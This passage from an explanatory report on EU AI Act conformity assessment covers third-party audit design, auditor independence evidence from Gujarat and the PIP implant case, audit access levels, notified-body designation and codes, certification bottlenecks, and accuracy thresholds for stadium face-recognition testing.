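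Documents may not be enough to show whether the program discriminates. Article 77(3), which the amendment left unchanged, allows the equality body to ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The authority must involve the equality body closely in the test. The test could be the first time anyone independent of the company and the city has run the program.

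Sending requests through one authority means that a small equality body does not have to argue with a software company about trade secrets, and that the authority learns what other regulators are worried about. But it also makes the equality body dependent on another office's staff and priorities, and the requirement to avoid "undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. Recital 36 of the amending regulation limits this problem by preserving any power that rights bodies have under other laws to go directly to the company or the deployer. How much that helps will vary between member states.

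A tenants' union or a newspaper has no rights under Article 77, because it is not a public authority. It can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but it needs a reason to suspect a breach, and the company and the city hold most of the documents that might provide one.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society, objects to relying so much on self-assessment. Its *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) argues that harmonised standards and internal assessments risk shifting regulatory power to private actors and weakening democratic oversight. The paper calls for independent third-party audits of high-risk systems. Its case is easy to understand from a tenant's point of view, since the company that profits from the program is the only one that certifies it.

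Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already places too many requirements on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the July 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real", despite the talk of simplification, and thinks they only gave the EU more time. Compulsory audits would add to the requirements that Raposo already considers excessive.

Audits would burden small providers more than large ones. Suppose an audit costs €60,000. A company with fifty cities as customers would pay €1,200 per city, while a start-up with two would pay €30,000 per city and might give up. Providers would also have to pay again after each substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. If every improvement like the reworked scoring of seasonal workers required another €60,000 audit, some companies would keep selling the unfair version.

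These costs could still be justified if audits found serious problems that companies had missed or hidden. But the Weizenbaum Institute's concern about private power also applies to many auditors. Notified bodies are often private companies, and the provider is their customer. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for this reason. A rule that simply required every provider to hire an auditor would create a large new market, in which auditors might compete by being lenient.

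Raji and colleagues care more about how audits are set up than how many there are. They favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also suggest an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. A national system for reporting incidents would help decide which products to audit first. Complaints alone would be a poor guide, because people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods often complain less. An authority would therefore also need to choose some products at random.

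Outsiders who assess a system without being invited need legal protection as well as access. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right to request data about a city's benefits software.

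Opening such systems to outsiders could expose tenants' private records or the company's trade secrets. This is a good reason to control access, but not to refuse it altogether. The journalists who examined Smart Check, for example, received only totals under their arrangement with Amsterdam.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends a skills framework for assessors, regular tests of competence, public registers, complaints and whistleblower procedures, published disciplinary decisions and, once the market allows, professional insurance. These measures would make it harder for incompetent firms to stay in business. But a competent auditor may still be lenient to keep a client, and there is good experimental evidence on how large this effect can be.

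### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether these audits were honest and whether a different arrangement would work better.

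Their experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to cover proper measurements.
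- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also took back-check readings at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

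The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where they did not depend on the plant for their pay, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

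This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers followed the new system's effect from auditors' pay to the pollution itself. However, they introduced its four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks.

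Conditions in Gujarat may also have been worse than they would be in Europe, where large certification companies have reputations to protect in many industries. But Raji and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to pick lenient ones, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. It seems reasonable to expect some bias from AI assessors whom the provider chooses and pays, although nobody has measured how much.

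Back-checks could work well for AI because they do not have to cover every assessment. Suppose an assessor falsifies reports for ten clients, and an authority independently checks each report with a probability of 20%. If every check exposes the fraud, the chance of catching the assessor at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An authority could check providers' own assessments in the same way, at roughly a fifth of the cost of auditing all of them. The evidence that this would work is only indirect, because the Gujarat experiment did not include plants that assessed themselves.

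In one respect, back-checks should be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but a second assessor can usually run the same test files through the same version of the program and expect the same scores. A back-check would therefore reveal invented figures. But no law sets a maximum gap in false alarms between seasonal workers and other tenants, so a back-check could not settle whether an assessor had been too generous in calling an accurately measured gap "acceptable".

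The amended AI Act adopts part of this approach for a small group of systems. If the AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly. For other biometric systems that need an outside assessment, the provider generally chooses and pays the notified body.

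### The PIP breast implants

An outside assessor can also fail by trusting its client too much. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) describes the checks that had missed this. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was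 using unapproved silicone.

Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU court what the law at the time required. The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

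The court also confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages directly (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). TÜV Rheinland had already had "a nightmare time in national courts", according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017). Results continued to differ between countries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but a Paris appeal court found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, consider what the ruling means for private certification in EU law more generally.

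In fairness to TÜV Rheinland's inspectors, PIP set out to deceive them, and the papers they should have read are much easier to identify now that the silicone fraud is known. One scandal also cannot show how often notified bodies fail, but this one suggests that independence and expertise are not enough if the manufacturer knows when the inspectors are coming and what they will look at. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies requires periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

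An AI provider could deceive an assessor by submitting a carefully tuned version of a program and selling a different one. A notified body could guard against this by running its test files on a copy that a customer is already using. If the scores differ from those in the provider's records, the notified body would have the kind of evidence that would have obliged the one in the PIP case to investigate.

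### What different kinds of access allow an assessor to conclude

Even an honest and suspicious assessor needs enough access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box* access, the assessor can only give the system inputs and look at the outputs. *White-box* access lets the assessor examine the model's internal workings, and *outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system and how people use it. Documents have their own row in the table because many assessments examine little else.

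| What the assessor can examine | What the assessor could learn about the housing-benefit program | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Which inputs the company lists, and whether it reports false alarms by group | Whether the documents describe the program the city runs |
| Inputs and outputs (black-box) | How the program scores chosen files, and whether uneven income alone raises a score | How it treats kinds of file that nobody tried |
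| The model's internal workings (white-box) | How the program combines features into a score, and where to search for failures | Whether the past cases it learned from were biased |
| Training data, source code and development records (outside-the-box) | Where a bias came from, and whether the company tested on files used in training | How the finished program behaves, unless the assessor can also run it |

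*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access. A certificate based on documents alone would meet neither standard.

Suppose an assessor queries the program with n randomly chosen files and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit for the failure rate. After 3,000 files without a serious failure, the assessor can be fairly confident that the program fails on fewer than one file in 1,000. In a city with 10,000 applications a year, that could still mean up to ten serious failures annually. The limit applies only to files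 like those in the sample, so it offers little reassurance about a family whose combination of circumstances did not appear there.

Black-box results can also mislead because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test can change the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access makes it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. It also allows *fine-tuning*, or further training, which can reveal abilities that a model does not normally show. These methods matter most for large general models. For a program with a few dozen inputs, well-chosen queries and a look at the training data may reveal most of what an assessor needs to know.

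Companies have sometimes opposed deeper access. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated, though it is partly right, since the source code of a system that learns from data may show how the company trained it but not what it learned. But that is a reason to give assessors the trained model and its data as well, rather than to limit them to queries.

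Trade secrets need not prevent outsiders from examining a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run their tests on the company's own servers, so they can study the model without copying it. They could also work in a secure room or under legally binding confidentiality rules.

The AI Act gives official assessors fairly wide access, but in stages. When a notified body assesses a biometric system under Annex VII, it can examine the technical documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. It can also require further tests or carry them out itself. It can ask for access to the trained model only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and market surveillance authorities must meet a similar condition before they can see source code. These conditions protect companies, but they could delay an investigation if a fault can be found only by examining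 the model itself.

The city receives the instructions for use but has to negotiate most other access. If it wants to run its own test files, or let a university do so, it should have that right written into the contract before signing. It should also ask any assessor to state what access the company allowed, because a finding of "no bias" is much stronger evidence when the assessor chose the test files and ran them on the version the city will use than when the assessor only read the company's documents.

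## How does an organisation become a body that may certify AI in the EU?

The company that sells the housing-benefit program can assess it without outside help, but a provider of face-recognition cameras that identify banned supporters at football stadiums needs a certificate from a notified body until a harmonised standard covers such systems. Suppose a testing company with long experience of ordinary security cameras wants to issue that certificate. Public authorities must first examine the testing company.

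### Accreditation, designation and notification

Three decisions stand between the testing company and its first certificate, and press releases often confuse them.

| Decision | Who takes it | What it means for the testing company |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The national accreditation body | It is competent to do a certain kind of assessment |
| Designation | The notifying authority | It meets the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies |
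| Notification | The notifying authority, which informs the Commission and the other member states | It may issue certificates under the Act, unless one of them objects in time |

Jacobs and colleagues explain that each country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. It checks applicants against the international standard for their type of work. EN ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for firms that audit management systems, and 17065 for firms that certify products, processes and services. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends 17065 for assessments under Annex VII, the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, because these assessments cover a product's technical documentation as well as the provider's management.

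The recommendation is not binding, but it seems right. A firm that met only the management-system standard could check whether the camera company investigates complaints, but not whether its cameras mistake one supporter for another.

Accreditation is optional. The testing company can instead send the notifying authority its own evidence of competence, but the Commission and the other member states then have two months to object rather than two weeks. A country can also ask its accreditation body to assess and monitor applicants on the notifying authority's behalf.

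### What the application contains

The testing company must apply in the country where it is established. Under Article 31 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, it must exist under the law of a member state and have legal personality. Bodies from outside the EU can take part only if their country has an agreement with the EU, so an American certifier would normally need a European subsidiary.

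The application must describe the assessments the company wants to do, the procedure for them and the types of AI system they cover. Since July 2026 these types have had fixed codes, listed in the EU regulation's new Annex XIV.

| Code | Covers |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in regulated products, with one code for each product law, such as toys (0102), lifts (0104) and medical devices (0111) |
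| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Expert systems, other symbolic AI, and search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0204 | Machine learning on structured data (0201), signals and audio (0202), text (0203), and images and video (0204) |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
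| AIH 0401 | Other emerging techniques, including agentic AI |

Codes that begin with AIP or AIB describe what a system is for, and those that begin with AIH describe how it works. The testing company needs at least one of each, so its application might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | A limited company registered in Austria |
| Procedure | Annex VII |
| Use | AIB 0201 |
| Technique | AIH 0204 |
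| Proof of competence | Accreditation certificate under EN ISO/IEC 17065, covering remote biometric identification |
| Designations under other EU laws | None |

These codes would allow the company to assess the stadium cameras. If the provider later added microphones that recognise people by their voices, the company would also need code AIH 0202 and would have to repeat the application and notification to add it.

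It is harder to tell which code covers agentic AI. An *agentic* system plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The stadium system would become agentic if it decided which cameras to search, compared the faces and sent stewards to a particular seat. Agents usually run on a large language model, which would put them under AIH 0301. But AIH 0401 covers techniques "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", and the annex doesn't define agentic AI, so a cautious applicant would ask for both codes.

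AIH 0401 also groups together techniques that may have little in common. A body could earn the code in 2027 for its knowledge of agents and still hold it in 2029, when the code also covers a quite different new technique that nobody on its staff understands. The Commission can add or move codes by delegated act, and giving agents their own code would probably be wise. Agents would not become subject to certification just because a code covers them. An agent that sorted housing-benefit applications, for example, would still not need assessment by a notified body.

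### What the notifying authority checks

Article 31 sets the requirements for the testing company, the most restrictive of which concern independence. The company must be independent of the camera provider, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, apart from systems they need for their own work. The company also may not do anything else that could compromise its judgment, particularly consultancy.

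Suppose the testing company earns a fifth of its revenue by advising camera makers on how to prepare their technical files. It would have to give up this work, because otherwise it might assess its own advice. A sister company could perhaps take over the advisory business, but the notifying authority would then have to decide whether the shared ownership threatened the testing company's impartiality. The Act requires impartiality throughout the organisation but does not expressly address sister companies.

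The company must always have enough technical, legal, scientific and administrative staff with experience of the relevant types of AI. It may subcontract part of an assessment, for example to a university laboratory that specialises in face recognition, but only if the provider agrees and the subcontractor also meets Article 31. The company remains fully responsible for the result and needs staff who can judge whether the laboratory did the work properly. Finding qualified staff may be the hardest requirement for a small certifier, because AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more.

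The remaining requirements are easier to check. Staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authority or where the law requires disclosure. The company needs suitable cybersecurity, which is important when the company may receive thousands of photographs of faces. It must also have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessments itself. The Act sets no minimum cover.

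Similar rules apply to the notifying authority. It may not offer assessments or commercial consultancy, and the officials who decide on a notification must not be the ones who assessed the applicant. It needs staff who understand information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights.

### Notification, monitoring and withdrawal

If the testing company passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic system. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, describes notification as the official statement that the authority has verified and designated a body. Its page also gives the impression that every high-risk system needs a notified body, but most of those in Annex III do not.

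The testing company may start work if nobody objects within the two weeks or two months allowed. If someone objects, the Commission consults the countries involved and the company, and then decides. Two weeks is hardly enough time to examine an applicant from scratch, so in practice other governments have to trust the accreditation.

They have good reason to care whether that trust is justified, because the provider of the stadium cameras can choose any suitable notified body in the EU. A lenient authority in one country could therefore let a weak assessor approve cameras for stadiums in all the others. The Act's main safeguard is Article 37, under which the Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt a body's competence. If the country concerned does not act, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

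The notifying authority keeps monitoring the company after designation. It can demand the company's files, including documents from providers, and must investigate if it suspects that the company no longer meets the requirements. If it finds a failure, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The company then has ten days to tell its customers.

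Some certificates can stay valid after a withdrawal. The authority must make the company withdraw those it should never have issued. The others stay valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. The new body must complete its own assessment within twelve months of the withdrawal. The authority in the provider's country can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to twelve months in total.

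These rules depend on another suitable body being available. If only two bodies in the EU hold the codes for the stadium cameras and the second is fully booked, withdrawing the first one's designation could force good products off the market along with bad ones, so an authority might hesitate to do it. A shortage of notified bodies can therefore weaken supervision as well as delay products.

### What changed in 2026 for existing notified bodies

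Many likely applicants already certify medical devices, lifts or other products. Before July 2026, they faced a separate procedure under the AI Act that would have repeated many of the same checks. Article 28(8) now lets them submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law. A body designated under several of the product laws in Annex I has to apply only once, and the AI designation then covers all of them. It normally deals with the same notifying authority as before.

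The combined procedure exists only where the product law provides for one. Recital 17 of the EU regulation mentions the laws on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics as examples, but repeats this condition. BSI (2026), a British certification company that also has a Dutch notified body, welcomed the change because it could shorten designation and build capacity faster. BSI would benefit from a simpler procedure, but its argument is plausible because checking the same insurance policy twice achieves little.

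The amendment also gives interim powers to bodies notified under a product law in Section A of Annex I. They may assess AI in products covered by that law before they have an AI designation, but only if an authority has already checked their independence, integrity and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31, including their knowledge of the types of AI concerned. A body designated for lifts ten years ago is unlikely to have passed such a check.

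Bodies with interim powers must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This date fits badly with the start of the high-risk rules for products on 2 August 2028. According to Recital 18, the interim powers last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would end about six months before manufacturers have to comply.

Article 43(3) itself requires the bodies to apply by January 2028 but does not expressly end their powers on that date. A body that applied on time and was still awaiting designation in August could argue that it may continue, while a competitor could cite the recital to argue that it may not. A manufacturer that wants to avoid this dispute should ask its notified body when it expects to be designated.

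### How a notified body assesses a product

Once the testing company is designated, the camera provider can apply to it under Annex VII. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot start several assessments at once and keep the most favourable. It can apply to another body after a refusal, but notified bodies must inform one another of the certificates they refuse.

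The testing company first checks whether the provider's quality management system includes adequate procedures for design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. For example, it might ask who investigates when a steward stops the wrong person, and whether the engineers are told what the investigation found.

The testing company then examines the technical file for the cameras. Among other things, the file must describe the training data, the main design choices, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and the risks to fundamental rights. It must also contain signed and dated test reports. If all the reports come from afternoon matches but most matches take place under floodlights, the testing company can require the provider to run more tests. It must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

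If the certifying body needs the training, validation and test data, it must get full access to them, possibly through a remote connection. It could then check whether the provider had used the same faces for training and testing, which would make the cameras look more accurate than they are. It can obtain the trained model only as a last resort.

The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendment would have ended the Annex VII checks on technical files and data for AI inside regulated products, so notified bodies would have lost the right to examine the data. BSI asked the legislators to restore the checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, a notified body might approve the manufacturer's procedures without ever testing the AI. The final regulation kept the checks.

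If the cameras meet the requirements, the testing company issues a certificate that identifies the system and states its conclusions and any conditions. If they don't, the company must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. This could be expensive, so the provider has good reason to have its data checked well before the rest of the product is finished.

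The provider can then draw up its declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the cameras, followed by the testing company's identification number. The EU database will show the certificate's number, its expiry date and a copy of the certificate. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability, so an injured person can still sue over a certified product.

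A certificate lasts at most four years for a biometric system and five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can renew it for up to the same period after a new assessment. In the meantime, the provider must report any planned change that might affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then either approves the change in a supplement to the certificate or requires a full new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in the technical file need no new assessment.

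The testing company must also audit the provider periodically, and may visit its premises and run new tests on the cameras. Jacobs and colleagues consider this surveillance essential for AI, because a single inspection cannot show how a system will behave after its data or surroundings change. The Act does not specify how often the audits must take place.

If the cameras no longer comply, the testing company gives the provider a deadline to correct the fault. If the provider misses it, the testing company must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against such decisions but does not specify who may use it, though the provider clearly can. A supporter whom the cameras have twice misidentified might try to challenge the certificate, but would probably have more success complaining to the market surveillance authority.

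### How many bodies are ready

DEKRA (2026), a large German testing group, announced on 10 March 2026 that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA described itself as the first body accredited under the AI Act. These uses match the three biometric codes that Annex XIV introduced four months later.

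DEKRA also described itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", and the trade publication Biometric Update repeated this in *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. But accreditation does not give a company the powers of a notified body, and DEKRA's announcement did not mention a notification. Before paying for an assessment, a provider should check that NANDO, the Commission's public register of notified bodies, lists the company under the AI Act with the right codes.

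Other announcements distinguish the two steps more clearly. CDX's *TÜV SÜD Accredited as Notified Body Candidate* (2026) reported in February that the Danish branch of TÜV SÜD, another German testing group, had received accreditation under the EU's battery law and would next seek recognition as a notified body.

An organisation cannot become a certifying body until its country has a working notifying authority. Member states had to name one by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. These delays were one reason for the 2026 amendment. In its proposal for the amendment, the European Commission also planned guidelines on the designation procedure. Germany's implementing law passed the Bundesrat, the upper house, only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026). TÜV-Verband is the association of the TÜV testing companies, some of which are likely to apply.

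The Future of Life Institute noted in June 2026 that the AI Act had not yet become part of the agreement that extends single-market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Until it does, a Norwegian certifier cannot claim to be established in a member state. This affects existing medical device bodies such as Norway's DNV Product Assurance, although its German sister company, DNV MEDCERT, could apply in Germany.

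Notified bodies expect difficulties. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI medical devices, and raises the possibility of bottlenecks. The members of the notified bodies' trade association, Team-NB, include BSI and two DEKRA companies, according to its *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026). Notified bodies' forecasts deserve attention because they know how many assessors they have and how long a file takes. But they also sell the assessments, and predicting a shortage helps them argue for quicker designation. Medical device law offers a way to check such forecasts against what happened.

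### The bottleneck in medical devices

The EU's current Medical Device Regulation dates from 2017. It tightened the requirements for devices and made notified bodies reapply for designation, even those that had certified devices for decades. They could apply from November 2017, but the first was not designated until January 2019. About twenty had been designated when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic.

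Manufacturers of existing devices had until May 2024 to replace their old certificates. In January 2023 the Commission proposed to postpone this deadline and published figures that explain why:

| Medical Device Regulation | Number |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies designated by January 2023 | 36 |
| Applications received by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| Certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| Old certificates due to expire from 2022 to May 2024 | 22,793 |
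| Of these, due to expire in the first five months of 2024 | 17,095 |
| New certificates that notified bodies expected to have issued by May 2024 | About 7,000 |

Notified bodies had issued about one certificate for every four applications, and a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Even by their own forecast, they would have replaced fewer than a third of the old certificates in time. This somewhat overstates the shortfall, because manufacturers can combine certificates or stop selling a device. But hospitals still risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe, and in March 2023 the legislators postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device.

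The shortage of notified bodies was only part of the cause. Many manufacturers also applied late or sent incomplete files, and three-quarters of the old certificates were due to expire within the same five months. By 2025 there were about fifty designated bodies, but more bodies could not have helped manufacturers that lacked clinical evidence.

The AI Act's biometric rules should create a smaller queue for certification at first. Stadium cameras on the market before 2 December 2027 need no certificate until their design changes significantly, so there is no large stock of old certificates to replace at once. Designation could also be quicker, because the AI Act does not require the joint assessments by national and Commission experts that slowed medical device designations.

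Time is nevertheless short for new systems. If an AI certificate took 13 to 18 months, a provider that wanted to start selling on 2 December 2027 would have had to apply between June and early November 2026. AI assessments may well be faster, since they do not involve clinical trials, but nobody has yet timed enough of them to know. On the same assumption, providers of AI in regulated products would have to apply between February and early July 2027, probably before many existing bodies have an AI designation.

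A new bottleneck is most likely in medical devices with AI. The extended deadlines for older devices fall at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, on either side of the date when the AI rules for products begin. The same notified bodies will face the last rush of older devices while they are learning to assess AI. A manufacturer whose notified body lacks the right codes will have to wait or transfer its device to another, which may already have a queue.

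Demand for assessments of systems that public authorities use could peak later, around 2 August 2030, when even unaltered systems must comply. A market surveillance authority, rather than a private body, would then have to assess face recognition for the police. Market surveillance authorities have almost four years to prepare, whereas the medical device bodies had almost seven before their original 2024 deadline.

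A provider whose certificate is late can seldom get permission to sell without it. Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can temporarily allow an Annex III system onto its national market for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. A camera company would not qualify merely because a busy notified body had kept it waiting a year for its certificate.

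## What do testing bodies measure AI products against?

A notified body that assesses the stadium cameras needs to know how accurate they must be, but the AI Act contains hardly any numbers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Under Article 9(8), providers must test a system before sale against metrics and thresholds that they defined in advance to suit its purpose. Neither article limits how many innocent supporters the cameras may flag.

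### From "appropriate accuracy" to a pass or fail

Suppose 40,000 people attend each match, and the cameras compare every face with a watchlist of 2,000 banned supporters. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts the stewards if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but lets more banned supporters through.

The tester first needs a *metric*, meaning a quantity to measure. As with the housing-benefit program, it is useful to measure two errors separately: the *false-alert rate* among people who are not on the watchlist, and the miss rate among those who are. The share of visitors whom the cameras classify correctly would be a bad choice. If ten banned supporters turn up, and the cameras catch nine of them but also flag 14 innocent visitors, they are right about 99.96% of the crowd, yet 14 of the 23 alerts are wrong.

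The tester then needs a dataset that resembles the conditions where the product will be used. Passport photographs would be a poor guide to faces in a moving crowd under floodlights, so the tester might film volunteers at the gates. It might film 10,500 people from each of four groups and put 500 from each group on a test watchlist. The provider must not have trained the software on these faces. The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra name adds another chance of a false match. A list ten times as long would produce almost ten times as many false alerts.

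Finally, each metric needs a limit. Suppose the limits are 0.1% for false alerts and 10% for misses, and the cameras must meet both in every group.

| Group | False alerts, lower setting | Misses, lower setting | False alerts, higher setting | Misses, higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.04% | 3% | 0.01% | 6% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 0.08% | 4% | 0.02% | 8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.10% | 4% | 0.03% | 8% |
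| Darker-skinned women | **0.30%** | 5% | 0.08% | **12%** |
| All | **0.13%** | 4% | 0.035% | 8.5% |

At the lower setting, the cameras wrongly flag too many darker-skinned women, and at the higher setting they miss too many of those on the list. If every setting in between also breaks one of the limits, the cameras fail. A tester who looked only at the bottom row would have passed them at the higher setting.

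The provider could reasonably object to the miss limit, arguing that misses need not be equally rare in every group because a banned supporter who gets in suffers no injustice. If only the false-alert limit applied group by group, the cameras would pass at the higher setting on the same measurements.

They might still fail because of chance. Eight false alerts among 10,000 darker-skinned women is 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.16%. A lenient tester would accept the observed rate, while a cautious one would require the top of the interval to be below the limit, which would mean filming more people or improving the software. The test plan has to specify which rule applies before anyone sees the results.

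A complete test would also cover the people who check the software's alerts at the gate. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must normally confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The test would measure how many false alerts two stewards approve when they have a few seconds to look and a queue is forming behind the supporter.

### How Europe writes its standards

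Harmonised standards should settle at least some of these choices once, so that providers and notified bodies do not each have to make them again. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request for standards. Experts appointed by the national bodies then write the drafts, while Commission officials observe and advise without a vote. A public enquiry follows. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a member country can comment during it without belonging to a standards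 body. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the result.

A product that follows a finished standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has checked the standard and cited it in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that two laboratories can verify compliance objectively. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail and with how they fitted together.

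European Parliament Research records that the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. In October 2025 they adopted a temporary fast track. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that critics think the smaller drafting group and shorter procedure weaken consensus, while supporters point out that the enquiry remains open. The critics have a point, since a consumer group that finds a serious gap in a draft that passes the enquiry may have to wait for the next version to see it fixed.

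Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the main standards. Those still in draft have numbers that begin with "pr".

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 and 18229-3 | Logging; human oversight | Draft |
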